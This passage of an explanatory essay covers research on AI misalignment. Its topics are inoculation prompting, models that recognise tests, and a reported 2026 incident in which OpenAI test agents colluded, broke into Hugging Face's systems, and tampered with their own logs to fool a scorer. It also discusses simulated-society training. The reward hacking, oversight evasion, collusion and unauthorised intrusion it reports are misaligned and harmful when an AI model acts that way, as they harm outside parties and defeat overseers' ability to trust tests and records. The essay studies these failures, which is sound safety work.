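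The first row is for a single question, and the others are averages over eight. The misbehaviour went well beyond the training examples, so the reminder brought back the general tendency, not just bad recipes or bad code. Nobody planted these triggers deliberately, and a tester who did not know about the fish would have no reason to ask about fishing.

Inoculated models also had triggers. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on data designed to make it adopt the identity of Hitler, along with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never did so when tested without the instruction, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers put it back. Some also gave Hitler's name when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

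That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models understood their permission. Someone who bluffs only because the rules allow it would stop when told that bluffing was forbidden. These models seem to have responded partly to familiar words. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced much narrower triggers.

Anthropic's result may be more robust than these. Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models to imitate answers written by other models, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning first. Both differences seem to reduce misalignment. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the original instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written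 them itself. In the second case, related and opposite instructions triggered no misaligned answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data was associated with a fall in misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

None of those experiments used reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows how much hidden misbehaviour inoculation leaves in a model like Claude. Both explanations seem partly right. What a model learns from an act depends on the context, but the model can pick up on incidental wording as well as the context the designers intended. A developer who writes "shortcuts are fine here" in a training environment also has to consider what the model will do when a customer writes something similar.

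### Knowing that it is a test

Developers test a model for bad habits before they release it. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model with evaluation awareness, which means it recognizes that it is probably being tested, can behave differently during the test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will see misbehaviour in 2% of them (0.2 × 10%). A later version that recognises 98% of tests will misbehave in 0.2% of them. It will look ten times safer, although it will behave the same with customers.

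Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem in a study with OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

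The researchers altered the model's reasoning to see whether recognizing a test affected its behavior. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more common when it described the situation as real. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognizing tests. The rules may well have helped too, but we can't tell how much from the headline figures.

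Measuring evaluation awareness directly is also difficult. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

More recent work suggests caution about such figures. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled records from the tests that developers now use on their leading models and from a range of real uses. They report that leading models can often recognise a test, but they found two sources of bias in earlier measurements. One was the choice of model that produced the records of real use, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in results and could change which model ranked as most aware. Models may sometimes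 be recognising the style of an older chatbot rather than the signs of a test. The other was the wording of the question, since a prompt that brought out one model's ability to spot tests could leave another close to guessing.

A ranking of models by evaluation awareness may therefore depend heavily on the method researchers used to produce it. Evaluation awareness is still a problem for safety tests, because a model can distort the results without recognising every test.

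A model that recognises a test may also take risks that it would avoid with a real customer, on the assumption that nothing in a test can do any harm. Tests would then make the model look worse than it is, but only as long as it could tell them from real use.

### Treating a real system as part of an exercise

The opposite mistake is to believe that something real is part of an exercise. Suppose a developer asks an agent to break into a fictional company's network, but a mistyped address leads to a real firm. An agent that attacks the firm is following its instructions as it understands them, but it wrongly believes the firm is fictional.

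An agent's training could make this mistake more likely. If 99 of every 100 offices it has encountered were replicas, it has reason to expect that the next one will be too. Even if it notices a detail that is ten times as common in real offices as in replicas, the odds are still about ten to one in favour of a replica. A person would reason differently, because nearly every office they have entered was real.

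In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The evidence mostly suggests that this was not a case of the same mistake. The best account of what the agents thought is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done and written. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

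Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software, as part of a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, although they had not meant to include impossible tasks. Agents stuck with such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

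The agents knew they were in a test. They had read the benchmark's paper and discussed its scoring at length. But they do not seem to have thought that Hugging Face was part of the test. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach". One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

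Some agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might run part of the test. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about the scoring program or reaching it. But one of the agents organising the work wrote that Hugging Face's systems were probably separate. An agent could also hope to find something useful there without believing that the attack was allowed.

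The agents' clearest mistake was believing that the checker would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the answer by other means. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out how to produce. Much of what they did next, including the attack, was an attempt to deceive the checker they had imagined.

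In this case, knowing they were being tested gave the agents a reason to falsify the evidence instead of making them behave well. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely considered hiding anything from people.

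A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another refused to let a fellow agent email a real researcher under false pretences, and that agent obeyed, although both were working from a computer the agents had no right to use. Between three and six agents considered telling a person what was going on, but none did.

Much of the evidence on whether agents thought they were doing something unintended comes from samples of only 10 to 30 records. The three people studying the records had far too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that its analysis tended to take the agents' point of view. This bias would probably make the agents look better, so it is unlikely to explain the evidence that they knew they were exceeding their instructions.

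### Where the habit came from

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains the agents' behaviour as reward hacking and traces some of the habit to training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the relevant training runs, it found that such cheating had become more common as the runs went on.

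Most of the cheating was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that an intelligent agent should often look for shortcuts, so it is hard to say where cheating starts. It also says that the agents sometimes tried to make the evaluator think they had not cheated, and were very open about this in their private reasoning. This fits the finding that the agents knew their methods were not the intended ones.

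This sequence resembles MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, in which rewards for small cheats preceded much worse behavior. But the agents did not turn generally malicious. Nearly everything they did was meant to help themselves or each other pass the test. Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to work together in some of their training. If that training explains their cooperation, a second habit, which OpenAI had wanted, also carried over.

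After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This is reassuring for customers, who use the model with that setup, but it also means that the habit depends heavily on context, like the misbehaviour in the models trained on fish recipes. The result covers one kind of task, and a model may act differently under untested instructions.

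The attack had consequences that no reset could undo. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion, shut the agents out and announced the breach without knowing whose agents they were.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar incidents, in which agents escaped from closed test environments to cheat on their tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to keep a log of such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst. An agent may mistake a real company for an exercise, or it may know the company is real and go ahead anyway. Both can leave the same traces on the company's computers,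 but they call for different remedies, because better information about where the agent is would help only in the first case.

### Raising agents in a simulated society

All of these agents learned from human text before they practised anything, so they already knew about tests, companies and hacking. In his 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed raising agents without this knowledge. They would live in closed simulated worlds, or simboxes, where developers could observe how they treated each other. Developers would keep the designs that produced kind agents, improve them and try again, and release an agent only after it had consistently behaved well.

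"LOVE" stands for "learning other's values or empowerment". Empowerment here means the ability to bring about many different futures, so a person with money, health and freedom has more of it than a prisoner. Cannell wanted agents, modelled on human empathy and love, that would learn what others value, or at least help them keep their options open.

Suppose a simulated village floods and one agent owns the only boat. The designers can watch whether it rescues its neighbours, charges them everything they have, or rows away. They can then rerun the flood with the agent so much more powerful than its neighbours that nobody could punish it for leaving them. This tests what the agent does with power, which is what people most need to know before giving it any. Nobody could run this test safely in the real world.

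Peter McCluskey's *Blog post review* (2022) considered the idea potentially important for AI safety. Readers objected that an artificial world has to be realistic for its tests to mean much, but a more realistic world could also teach an agent more about how to get out. They also thought the approach might take more computing power than anyone would use, particularly if the agents had to become intelligent without human text.

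A more basic objection is that care for simulated companions may not extend to people. An agent brought up in the village has learned to help beings that look, talk and live in certain ways, and its care might depend on any of these features. In the fish recipes example, a model's good behaviour turned out to depend on a detail that nobody would have thought to check. A rule about "neighbours" could also apply only to simulated ones, just as the other agent's rule against cutting down "trees" might cover only digital trees.

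A defender of the proposal can reply that designers should vary the companions, just as robot makers vary friction and lighting. If companions differ greatly in size and speed of thought, and some speak while others only gesture, then caring about looks or speech will not be enough. The only thing they all share is that they want things and can be helped or thwarted. An agent that has learned to respond to that should also respond to it in people. Empowerment suits this reply because it doesn't depend on having a particular kind of body or particular goals.

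The reply has merit, but all such variation has a weakness. Every companion in every village is simulated, so no amount of practice there can show how an agent will treat someone who is not. An agent could learn to care about everything that has wants, or only about things with wants in its own world, and its behavior would look the same either way until its release. The human precedent is mixed, since people often help strangers and animals quite unlike anyone they grew up with, but many who love their dogs give little thought to pigs.

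On release, the agent also learns that its world was a simulation and its makers were watching, which it did not know during any of its tests. Designers could test how it reacts by pretending to release it but placing it in a second simulation. After one or two of these false releases, though, the agent would have good reason to suspect that the real world was another test. It might then keep behaving well for fear of being watched, or it might conclude that the people it met were not real.
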